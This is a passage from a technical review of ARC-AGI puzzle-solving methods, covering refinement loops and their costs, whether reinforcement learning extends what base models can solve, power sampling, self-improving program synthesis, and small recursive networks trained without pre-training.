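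Checking instructions in English is less reliable than checking Python programs, because a program gives the same output every time, while a model can misread a correct instruction and make it look wrong. Berman complained that models would describe an object as symmetrical when it plainly wasn't, and failed to recognize the error even when corrected. He changed both the model and the language between his two systems, so comparing them doesn't show which change mattered more.

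### The price of an extra point

By late 2025, commercial reasoning models already searched and checked within their chains of thought. ARC Prize (2025) reported in its review of that year's contest that refinement loops around these models still raised scores considerably. Its main example came from Poetiq, a start-up whose loop also determines when to stop. ARC Prize verified the system on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro as the model.

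TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the exact cost, and also the cost of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The last two columns below are calculated from the scores and costs, with plain Gemini 3 Pro as the starting point.

| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per task for each added point | Cost of each extra puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | $30.57 | $1.29 | $129 |
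| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 | $5.45 | $545 |

Over 100 puzzles, the loop costs $2,976 more than plain Gemini 3 Pro and solves 23 more, or $129 per additional puzzle solved. That is about 50 times the plain model's cost of about $2.61 per solved puzzle, though still much less than Deep Think's cost per additional puzzle. TechTalks also reports that Poetiq's system makes fewer than two requests per puzzle on average, which is hard to reconcile with a bill 38 times that of the plain model.

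Running a model in a loop can be cheap if the model itself is cheap. According to The Decoder, Poetiq says its system scored over 40% on ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent per task using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model.

### The same loop with different models

Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) is especially useful because Imbue ran three different models in essentially the same system. Like Berman's first system, Imbue's system evolves Python programs. It runs for up to 16 rounds per puzzle and picks parent programs at random, favoring those with higher scores. Sometimes it asks the model to rethink the puzzle completely instead of making a small repair.

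Imbue also tried to address programs that fit the examples but fail the test. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, every worked example has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test grid has a yellow line that doesn't reach all the way across, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for red will pass the examples but fail the test. Imbue therefore bases 90% of a program's score on matching the examples, 7% on a model's judgement of whether the program suits the test inputs, and 3% on simplicity, with fixed colours and long code lowering the score. This is within the rules because any solver can see the test inputs.

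The table shows Imbue's results on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set. The last column is the gain divided by the share of puzzles the model alone got wrong.

| Model | Alone | With Imbue's system | Cost per task | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 | 59% |

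Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the fewest points because it had the least room to improve, but search fixed a larger share of its failures than of the other two models' failures. So search and model quality seem to reinforce each other. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the Gemini 3.1 Pro run cost over three times as much per puzzle. The better model also may not have had better pre-training, because the three models differ in their later training and perhaps in how many ARC-like puzzles they have seen.

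These public-set scores are weaker evidence than Poetiq's semi-private one, because developers may have trained their models on the public puzzles. Imbue submitted its system for semi-private testing but learned that ARC Prize had paused new community evaluations. Imbue also cites a score of 97.9% at $11.77 per task for another developer, Confluence Lab, but that score is from the public set too.

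*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), from the same period, describes a different kind of search. It reports 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 per task, when the best single model listed had 54.2%, and 76.1% on the public set. The system generates up to 29 answers by working from text, images and code separately. Three AI judges then read all the reasoning side by side and choose two grids. Land found that repeated refinement made the results worse, because later attempts stayed too close to earlier ones. Refinement helped Greenblatt because GPT-4o in 2024 made many small errors that a second look could fix. On a puzzle that defeats current models, the first idea is more likely to be wrong altogether, and refining it doesn't help.

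### Missing rules and wrong choices

When a search fails, either it never produced the right rule or it produced the rule but chose a different one. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, measured how often each kind of failure happened. They ran one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, with thinking mode off, on all 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

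DeepSeek scored 15.5% when it answered directly and 30% when it had to write out its reasoning first. Moghe and Chin then split the work into two stages. Five copies of the model study the examples and write notes on possible patterns. Five more read the notes and each write a program, with one chance to correct it if it passes at least half of the examples. The system ranks the programs by how many examples they pass, merges those that give the same test grid, and submits the top two grids. This raised the score to 57.5% at $0.25 per task. (The 15.5% and 30% allowed only one attempt, but the two-stage system would still have scored 54.75% with one.)

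Its selection step achieved about 95% of the highest score possible with the five programs. That implies that at least one program was right on about 61% of the puzzles. No program was right on the other 39% or so, while poor choices lowered the score by only about 3 points. On most puzzles, either nearly all of the programs were right or none were.

Moghe and Chin concluded that a better way of choosing would barely help and that the system needed more varied ideas. To test this, they let the program writers request new pattern notes when they got stuck and include a list of the ideas that had already failed.

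| | Two-stage system | With new exploration |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen program is right | 46.4% | 56.2% |
| At least one of five is right | about 61% | about 71% |
| Final score, two attempts | 57.5% | 67.25% |
| Cost per task | $0.25 | $0.62 |

The average program improved by almost exactly as much as the final score, so the gain came from better proposals. The new system solved 45 puzzles that the old one missed, and in 31 of them the winning program came from a writer that had requested new notes. By contrast, removing the correction step from the original system lowered the score by only 0.75 points, which could be chance. Moghe and Chin saw writers detect that a rule was failing and then patch it repeatedly when they needed a different rule.

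In one puzzle, an arithmetic rule and a geometric rule both fit every example, but only the geometric rule was right. All five writers in the original system chose the arithmetic rule. In the new system four still did, but the fifth requested more notes and found the geometric rule. Merging identical answers was essential because it counted the four wrong programs as one candidate, which left the second attempt free for the right one.

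The diagnosis applies to small searches with a fairly good verifier. Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem on MATH, where 10,000 samples nearly always included a right answer but no available method could pick it out. Land's system falls between these cases. Its judges solved seven more test grids than a majority vote would have, but on one puzzle Land describes, all 29 candidates were wrong, so no judge could have helped. Five failed attempts also don't show that a model can't find a rule, since a model that finds it once in 50 tries on average will miss it in all five about 90% of the time.

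### Where good proposals come from

These gains come from extra tries, feedback, better prompts and a way of choosing among the results, and in Land's case from combining several companies' models. They can't come from new training on the puzzles, because the weights are fixed. But Greenblatt pointed out that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would fail, so he thinks GPT-4o must learn something from the examples in its prompt, though much less reliably than a person does.

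Moghe and Chin repeated their experiment with a second open model, Qwen3-235B, on 99 of the puzzles. Answering directly, the two models scored about the same, 17% for Qwen and 15% for DeepSeek. In the full system, with three program writers instead of five, Qwen reached 55% and DeepSeek 70%. The search procedure was the same, so DeepSeek's larger gain came from a difference between the models that their direct-answer scores did not predict.

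That something could be pre-training, later training or familiarity with ARC. Even with its thinking mode off, DeepSeek V3.2 is far from a base model, because its developers had already used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning and its performance on agent tasks. A fixed-weight experiment holds all of that constant.

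## Whether reinforcement learning extends what the base model can solve

Researchers test what reinforcement learning adds by giving a base model and the reasoning model trained from it the same large number of tries at each problem, then comparing which problems each can solve.

### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the verifier gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, the most widely used algorithm, then gives each answer an advantage:

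advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in other answers less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, each right answer has an advantage of only +0.58, so a right answer has more influence when right answers are rare.

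If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. When the model solves a problem only once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight contains a correct answer just 0.8% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning therefore provide no signal. The model also learns only from answers it wrote itself, which is why many researchers doubt that this kind of training can add anything new.

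Comparing pass@k before and after training tests that doubt, because a base model that already has the solutions should catch up as k grows.

### The point where the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and problems with images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The starting models for programming and image problems had already had some fine-tuning. They allowed up to 128 tries per problem on the easier mathematics sets and 1,024 on harder ones such as AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

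The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one try, but the base models matched them after tens or hundreds of tries and then surpassed them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. The pattern was similar for DeepCoder-14B, one of the strongest open coding models of the time, and the model it was trained from.

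Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from a set called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, one try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

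The first 150 steps helped about equally on training problems and new ones. The next 300 added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and coverage of new problems fell by more than 4 points. Much of the later gain seems to be specific to the training problems.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model missed and missed four that the starting model solved. Yue and colleagues also found that, on two AIME problems, the base model was about as likely to write the trained model's solutions as the ones it most readily wrote itself.

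"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent without creating new ones, a view often called sharpening. A comparison with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions and can learn new methods from them, supports this. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries tested. Comparing models this way can therefore detect new ability, at least when a teacher provides it.

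### Gains and losses behind the average

With many tries, the base model overtakes its RL-trained versions less consistently than the headline result suggests. Yue and colleagues tested six training algorithms on held-out Omni-MATH problems. Given 256 tries per problem, the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the problems at least once, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model.

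Reinforcement learning can also change which problems a model solves while its average score stays similar. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen base model solved 238 of 377 programming problems. A version trained on both mathematics and code solved 228, including 12 that the base model had missed, but failed 22 that the base model had solved. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's coverage of AIME 2025 from 23 problems to 25 but lowered that of Google's Gemma from 20 to 18.

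Differences this small could partly be luck. Qwen's coverage of AIME 2024 fell by two problems. In 1,024 tries, the base model had solved one of them three times and the other only once. A model that solves a problem once in 1,024 tries on average will miss it in a fresh set of 1,024 about 37% of the time. Still, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that across the benchmarks and models studied, more problems lost a verified solution after training than gained one.

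*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces these losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training can make the model settle on one approach to such a problem and use a rare correct approach even less often. Search over the trained model can then miss answers that search over the base model would have found.

### When the reasoning is wrong but the answer is right

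AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, and high coverage might partly reflect luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer was right and its chain of thought was sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, and had a smaller reasoning model check each chain several times.

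The base model caught up with the trained model under the usual measure, but under the stricter one the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for up to 1,024 tries. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The gap mostly disappeared on two easier sets because the base model found sound solutions within a few tries, and training made no difference on Minerva.

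Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand, but the judge can still make mistakes. If it rejects sound solutions because they are untidy or skip steps, it will underrate the base model. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions to AIME problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that luck doesn't explain all of the base model's correct answers. Lucky guesses are also a poor explanation for the crossing in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

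Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding right answers can teach sound reasoning. Suppose a sound chain leads to the right answer with probability α and an unsound one with a smaller probability β. If a share s of the model's chains are sound and the rewards have standard deviation σ, a sound chain has an average advantage of (1 − s)(α − β)/σ. This is positive, so training makes sound chains more common. But the proof is compatible with sharpening, because it concerns chains that the model already produces some of the time.

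On ARC, the closest equivalent of a lucky AIME answer is a wrong rule that happens to give the right grid.

### Training for longer

The best-known case for longer training comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, explains that this penalty eventually outweighs the reward, so training stalls after a few hundred steps. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model so that training can continue.

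Liu and colleagues concluded that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. They suspected that earlier experiments had missed this because they trained on a single subject and stopped too soon. Wen and colleagues add that the ProRL work found new reasoning patterns but also some loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues' results partly fit the argument about the penalty, since adding one barely changed first-try accuracy but greatly reduced coverage at 128 tries. But coverage also fell during training in their runs without a penalty.

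*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that the findings may conflict because the training runs differed in length. Early training mostly strengthens solutions the model already favours, which can narrow its coverage, while much longer training gives it a chance to explore rarer ones. If so, 450 steps on 2,000 mathematics problems may show only the narrowing.

### Old skills in new combinations

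Sharpening can also look like new ability. Suppose a puzzle requires three separate steps, and a base model has a 1% chance of taking each one. It will solve the puzzle about once in a million tries, so 1,000 tries will almost certainly fail. But it will solve easier puzzles that need only one of the steps often enough to provide a training signal. If practice on those raises each probability to 50%, the model will solve the three-step puzzle 12.5% of the time, even though training has only made existing steps more likely.

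Several experiments test this idea with artificial tasks, where researchers can control what a model has already learned. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a model trained on problems from an artificial grammar. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 tries, but afterwards it could solve them within 16. Reinforcement learning first strengthened the individual steps and then combined them into shorter procedures. This required earlier training to teach the model both the basic facts and how to organise the steps.

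*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a related experiment in which models learned two functions, f and g, but never saw them combined as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning helped them learn the combination and apply what they had learned in new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares two starting points for reinforcement learning. When a model had learned the component skills separately, the trained version's lead over the original grew with the number of tries, up to 512. When a model had instead memorised the combined task, the original caught up with the trained version by 32 tries. The pass@k test can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same training method, depending on what the model learned beforehand.

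Reinforcement learning helped much less when the model lacked an essential strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that could reason only forward levelled off at about 60% on longer problems, and models that could reason only backward levelled off at about 50%. Neither developed the missing strategy. A model exposed to both strategies learned which one to use and got better at using it.

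*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a similar limit in a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote programs to simulate bouncing objects. After a long plateau, its success rate on the training tasks jumped at around step 200. The trained model solved 60–70% of certain new combinations, such as a rotating box that also moves, which it had almost never solved before. It still almost never solved problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as special repeating paths. ARC-AGI-2 deliberately combines simple ideas, so reinforcement learning could make a real difference there without giving a model any new basic concept.

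### Tasks with several turns

Yue and colleagues suggested that training with feedback over several turns might go beyond the base model's limits. A later paper, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), supports this. Its trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of tries grew, across three training algorithms and several models, on tasks that included a grid game and programming.

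Training can raise a model's coverage, the share of tasks it solves at least once in many tries, without teaching it what the reward was meant to teach. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) studies agents that train by predicting what they will observe next. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the untrained model solved 56% of the tasks within 64 tries. Training with a random reward raised this to 87%, about as high as training with the correct one. The correct reward mainly helped on the first try, when agents trained with it solved 37% of the tasks, compared with 30% for those trained with the random one.

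Measuring how reinforcement learning affects coverage requires a control. Training with a random reward provides one, because it shows how much coverage can change even when the reward carries no information about the task.

### Getting the answers out without training

Even when a base model can solve a problem, it may need several tries to do so. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 tries, but a single try succeeded only 23.5% of the time on average.

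Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get similar gains from base models without training or a verifier. Their method, power sampling, uses only the probability p(y) that the model assigns to each complete answer y. It samples answers in proportion to p(y)^α, usually with α = 4, which makes the most likely answers even more likely.

Lowering a model's temperature, the usual way to make its output less random, differs from power sampling because it sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time. Suppose one complete answer starts with A and has a probability of 40%, while three others start with B and have 20% each. Ordinary sampling starts with A 40% of the time. Sharpening only the first token with α = 4 lowers this to 16%, because the answers starting with B have more total probability. Power sampling with the same α raises it to 84%, because it sharpens the probabilities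 of complete answers, and the one starting with A is the most likely.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the method. The model writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. The algorithm keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is. With their settings, this takes almost nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once.

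| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Lower temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but lowering the temperature recovered 67% with no extra tokens. On programming, power sampling did better than the model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. With many tries, its coverage also stayed close to the base model's, while the trained model's levelled off. The same work reports a larger advantage for power sampling on Phi-3.5-mini, but this result is less informative because reinforcement learning had made that model worse at programming.

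Later work has reduced the compute that power sampling needs. For example, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) rewrites answers mainly where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain.

### A few choices that the base model would not make

Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model whose accuracy reinforcement learning had raised from 10.0% to 19.3%. With the same length limit, power sampling did no better overall than always picking the model's most likely token, and its answers more often got stuck in repetition or ended without a result. On MATH-500, power sampling added about 2 points, while reinforcement learning added 13.

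In a further experiment, the base model wrote the answers, but the trained model's token was used wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from training. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. With the same opening but the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement, accuracy was 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's particular choices.

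These answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so changing four percent of the tokens means roughly 250 changes per answer. Some of those changes came early and affected everything that followed. The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, although it has to run both models at every step.

These results distinguish two processes that are both often called sharpening. Power sampling favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability, while reinforcement learning favours answers that a verifier has marked correct. On easier problems, these are often the same answers. On hard problems, the trained model seems to have learned which of several plausible steps to take, and it can apply this to new problems without a verifier. The base model may already have been able to produce each step, but knowing when to take it is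 a separate and useful ability.

### How training can absorb search

Training a model on the results of a search makes it more likely to find a good solution early the next time, because its weights now encode some of what the search found. If training raises the success rate per try from 1% to 50%, for example, users need one try instead of about 69 for an even chance of success.

After a round of reinforcement learning, the next search starts from a better model, so it can reach solutions that the first search almost never would have. Repeated rounds can therefore find solutions that no practical search of the original model would, even if each round only reinforces what the last search found.

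*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) applied this idea to ARC-AGI-1 with a system called SOAR. For each puzzle, an open language model writes 3,000 Python programs and attempts 3,000 corrections. SOAR then chooses two output grids by a vote that gives more weight to programs that do better on the worked examples. It fine-tunes the model on a selection of the programs and successful corrections, then repeats the process. This is supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but the model still learns from its own attempts.

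SOAR can also learn from failures. A program that keeps the smaller-numbered colour gives the wrong answer to the toy puzzle, but it correctly solves a different puzzle whose rule is to keep that colour. SOAR runs the faulty program on the original inputs, treats its outputs as the right answers, and adds the result to the training data. It can therefore get training data from puzzles that the model has never solved.

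Pourcel and colleagues tested five models on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. With a single program per puzzle, none solved more than 2.5%. The table shows their scores with the full search, before and after different kinds of training.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on its own programs | Trained on all five models' programs | After two more rounds on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
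| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.6% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

The last column shows results with a form of test-time training that doesn't use the test puzzles' answers. Combining the programs of all five models, up to 30,000 per puzzle, raised the score to 52%. At least one program was right on 57% of the puzzles.

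More search alone didn't produce the same gain. The smallest model stopped improving after about 5,200 programs per puzzle. Pourcel and colleagues gave that model a budget of 12,600 programs without fine-tuning, which used as much computation as one full round of searching, training and searching again. The fine-tuned version still did far better. Fine-tuning took only about 5% of the computation.

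Only part of the gain came from self-improvement. Training a model on its own programs raised its score by about 5 points on average, and training on programs pooled from several models added about 11 more. The pooled data also came from more rounds of search, which may explain some of the additional gain. Still, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can gain a lot by learning from another model's solutions.

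SOAR's results also don't show whether the models learned general ways to find rules or only which rules ARC puzzles tend to use. SOAR trains on 400 public ARC puzzles and on new ones made from its own mistakes, and Pourcel and colleagues tested it only on ARC.

### From small open models to frontier models

Wen and colleagues note that the cost of reinforcement learning has kept most studies to fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. Many of those studies trained on one subject for a few hundred steps. Frontier developers can train for longer on a much wider range of tasks, including multi-turn tasks, and add solutions written by other models. All of these could expand coverage, so the crossing that Yue and colleagues found is weak evidence about the limits of a frontier model.

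Reinforcement learning gives a model no useful signal from a problem if every attempt fails, so this limit should apply to models of any size. But a stronger base model will solve more of the hard problems, and a developer can train it on easier problems first to build the necessary skills. Better pre-training and reinforcement learning may therefore strengthen each other.

A fairly simple experiment could test this on ARC. A developer could sample a frontier base model 1,000 times on each puzzle, use the worked examples as the verifier, and compare the base model's coverage with that of the finished reasoning model. No developer seems to have published such a test, and outsiders can't run it on the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because those companies don't release the base models.

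## Systems with no pre-training at all

If the gains on ARC depend on what models learn in pre-training, a system without it should solve almost none of the puzzles. Outsiders can't test this by rebuilding a frontier model without pre-training, but several researchers have built small systems that never learn from text or photographs. Some of these train only on ARC-style puzzles, one trains on a single puzzle at a time, and one has no neural network.

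### One puzzle and nothing else

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, the most extreme of the neural systems. The network has 76,000 weights, about 100,000 times fewer than a language model with 8 billion. It starts every puzzle with random weights and trains only on that puzzle's grids.

CompressARC relies on the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that describes the data most briefly. Applied to the toy puzzle, the principle favours the shortest computer program that prints the whole puzzle, with any grid allowed in place of the missing answer. Storing the three example outputs cell by cell takes about 90 bits, because there are 27 cells and each can have any of ten colours. A program that contains the rule can instead work out those outputs from the inputs. The shortest program will then normally apply the same rule to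 the test grid, since making an exception would take extra code.

Trying every possible program would take far too long, so CompressARC trains a network to do the compressing:

1. It draws a set of random numbers, z, from bell curves whose centres and widths it can adjust.
2. The network turns z into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, including the missing one.
3. CompressARC calculates the cost of describing the puzzle this way. The missing grid adds nothing to the cost, because any answer is allowed there.
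4. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, changes the weights and the bell curves slightly to lower the cost. The cycle then repeats.

The cost has two parts:

cost = KL(adjusted bell curves ‖ standard bell curves) + cross-entropy on the known grids

The first part is the information needed to specify z, and the second is the information needed to correct the network's mistakes. CompressARC runs 2,000 of these cycles per puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes, and may submit two answers. It does not list candidate rules or branch between them.

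Liao and Gu followed this process on a puzzle in which lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 cycles the network was copying the dividing lines into its answer. After 350 it was colouring the outer boxes correctly, and by 1,500 it had settled on the right grid. Only four of the 18 groups of numbers in z still held information. This included the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person might write the rule. In some repeat runs, one of the four groups lost its information, and the network then usually failed to find the answer.

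CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles. Liao and Gu also trained a U-Net, a standard type of image network, on the same examples, and it solved 0.75%. So training on a puzzle's own examples achieves very little without the right objective and network design. The U-Net differed in both, so this comparison can't separate their effects. On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scores about 4%, according to ARC Prize.

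### Taking apart the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million weights and scored 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. They trained it on the worked examples of 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles. This is fair because any solver gets to see those examples, and the test answers stayed hidden.

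HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast module for details, which its developers modelled loosely on the brain. An outer loop feeds the model's draft back in for the model to improve. To get more training data, the developers rotated, flipped or recoloured each puzzle to create as many as 1,000 altered copies.

The model attracted a lot of attention, so ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set and 2% on the ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set. The ARC-AGI-1 score was 9 points lower than the model's score on the public set. Some drop was normal because nobody had matched the difficulty of the public and semi-private sets, though this one was on the high side. ARC Prize would have expected a model overfitted to the public puzzles to score about 10% or less.

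It then changed parts of the system one at a time and measured the effect on the public evaluation set.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Score falls by about 5 points or less |
| Train with one refinement instead of none | Score rises by 13 points |
| Train with up to eight rounds of the outer loop instead of one | Score doubles |
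| Train only on the 400 evaluation puzzles' examples | Score falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Score hardly changes |

HRM's two-module hierarchy contributed little. Even the model's 5-point advantage over a plain transformer may partly reflect the extra computation it uses. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two other ablation studies, which test a system by removing parts of it. Both also found that the two-module design was not the main cause of HRM's performance.

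The outer loop mattered much more, but mostly during training. When ARC Prize trained a model with up to 16 rounds and tested it with only one, it scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one round. Adding rounds at test time helped less. Training with refinement also improved HRM's first answers, whereas in Greenblatt's and Berman's systems, where the model's weights never changed, refinement could only improve the drafts.

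When HRM answers a puzzle, it is given only the test input and an identification number for that version of the puzzle, not the worked examples. It must have learned in training which transformation goes with that number, so a finished HRM can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. ARC Prize compares this training to program synthesis, with the program stored in the network's weights instead of written as code. It suspects that programs stored this way won't generalise well, but it hasn't tested this.

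### Seven million weights, used many times

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept HRM's outer loop but replaced its two modules with a single network of two layers. The result, called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), has about 7 million weights. It keeps track of the puzzle input x, a draft answer y, and a set of working numbers z, which serve a similar purpose to a chain of thought. One improvement step goes as follows:

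1. The network updates z six times, using x, y and the current z.
2. It updates the draft y once, using the new z.
3. It repeats the first two stages twice more.

TRM takes up to 16 of these improvement steps. Each involves 21 updates through two layers, or 42 layers of computation, so 16 steps amount to 672 layers. The extra computation comes from running the same two layers again instead of writing a chain of thought. Training compares TRM's draft with the correct answer after every step.

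On the public evaluation sets, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 21.0% and 0.0% for a network of 27 million weights that predicted the answer directly. TRM's scores depend on a vote over up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, so they reflect repeated attempts as well as recursion.

Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that TRM beat much larger language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini's scores come from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses the semi-private sets. HRM scored 9 points lower on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set than on the public one, and a similar drop would eliminate TRM's lead on that benchmark.

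The figure of 7 million weights is also a little misleading because it leaves out the separate list of 512 numbers that TRM stores for each altered copy of each puzzle. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 copies of each, these lists add about 490 million trained numbers, although TRM uses only one list at a time.

Later recursive models have improved on these scores. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and cites 53.8% and 16.0% for URM, a related system that was trained differently. But a high score for a recursive model doesn't show that recursion caused it. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) noted that it was unclear how much of TRM's performance came from its architecture, from test-time compute or from built-in assumptions about the task.

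### The same score for 67 cents

An ordinary transformer can match TRM. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by a developer who writes as mvakde, describes training one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single gaming graphics card. The model scored 44% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The 67 cents covers both training and answering all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Training TRM took about three days on four H100s, which are far more expensive data-centre chips.

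The model has eight layers and no recursion. The same developer's previous model, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, scored 27.5% for about $2. The largest improvements came from a more modern transformer design, more varied and better-shuffled data, and twice as many layers.

These experiments let us compare how much the systems gain from training on other puzzles. All scores below are for the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set.

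| System | Puzzles it trained on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Only the one it was solving | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | Only the one it was solving | 20% |
| mvakde's transformer | Only the one it was solving | 20% |
| HRM | The 400 evaluation puzzles | 31% |
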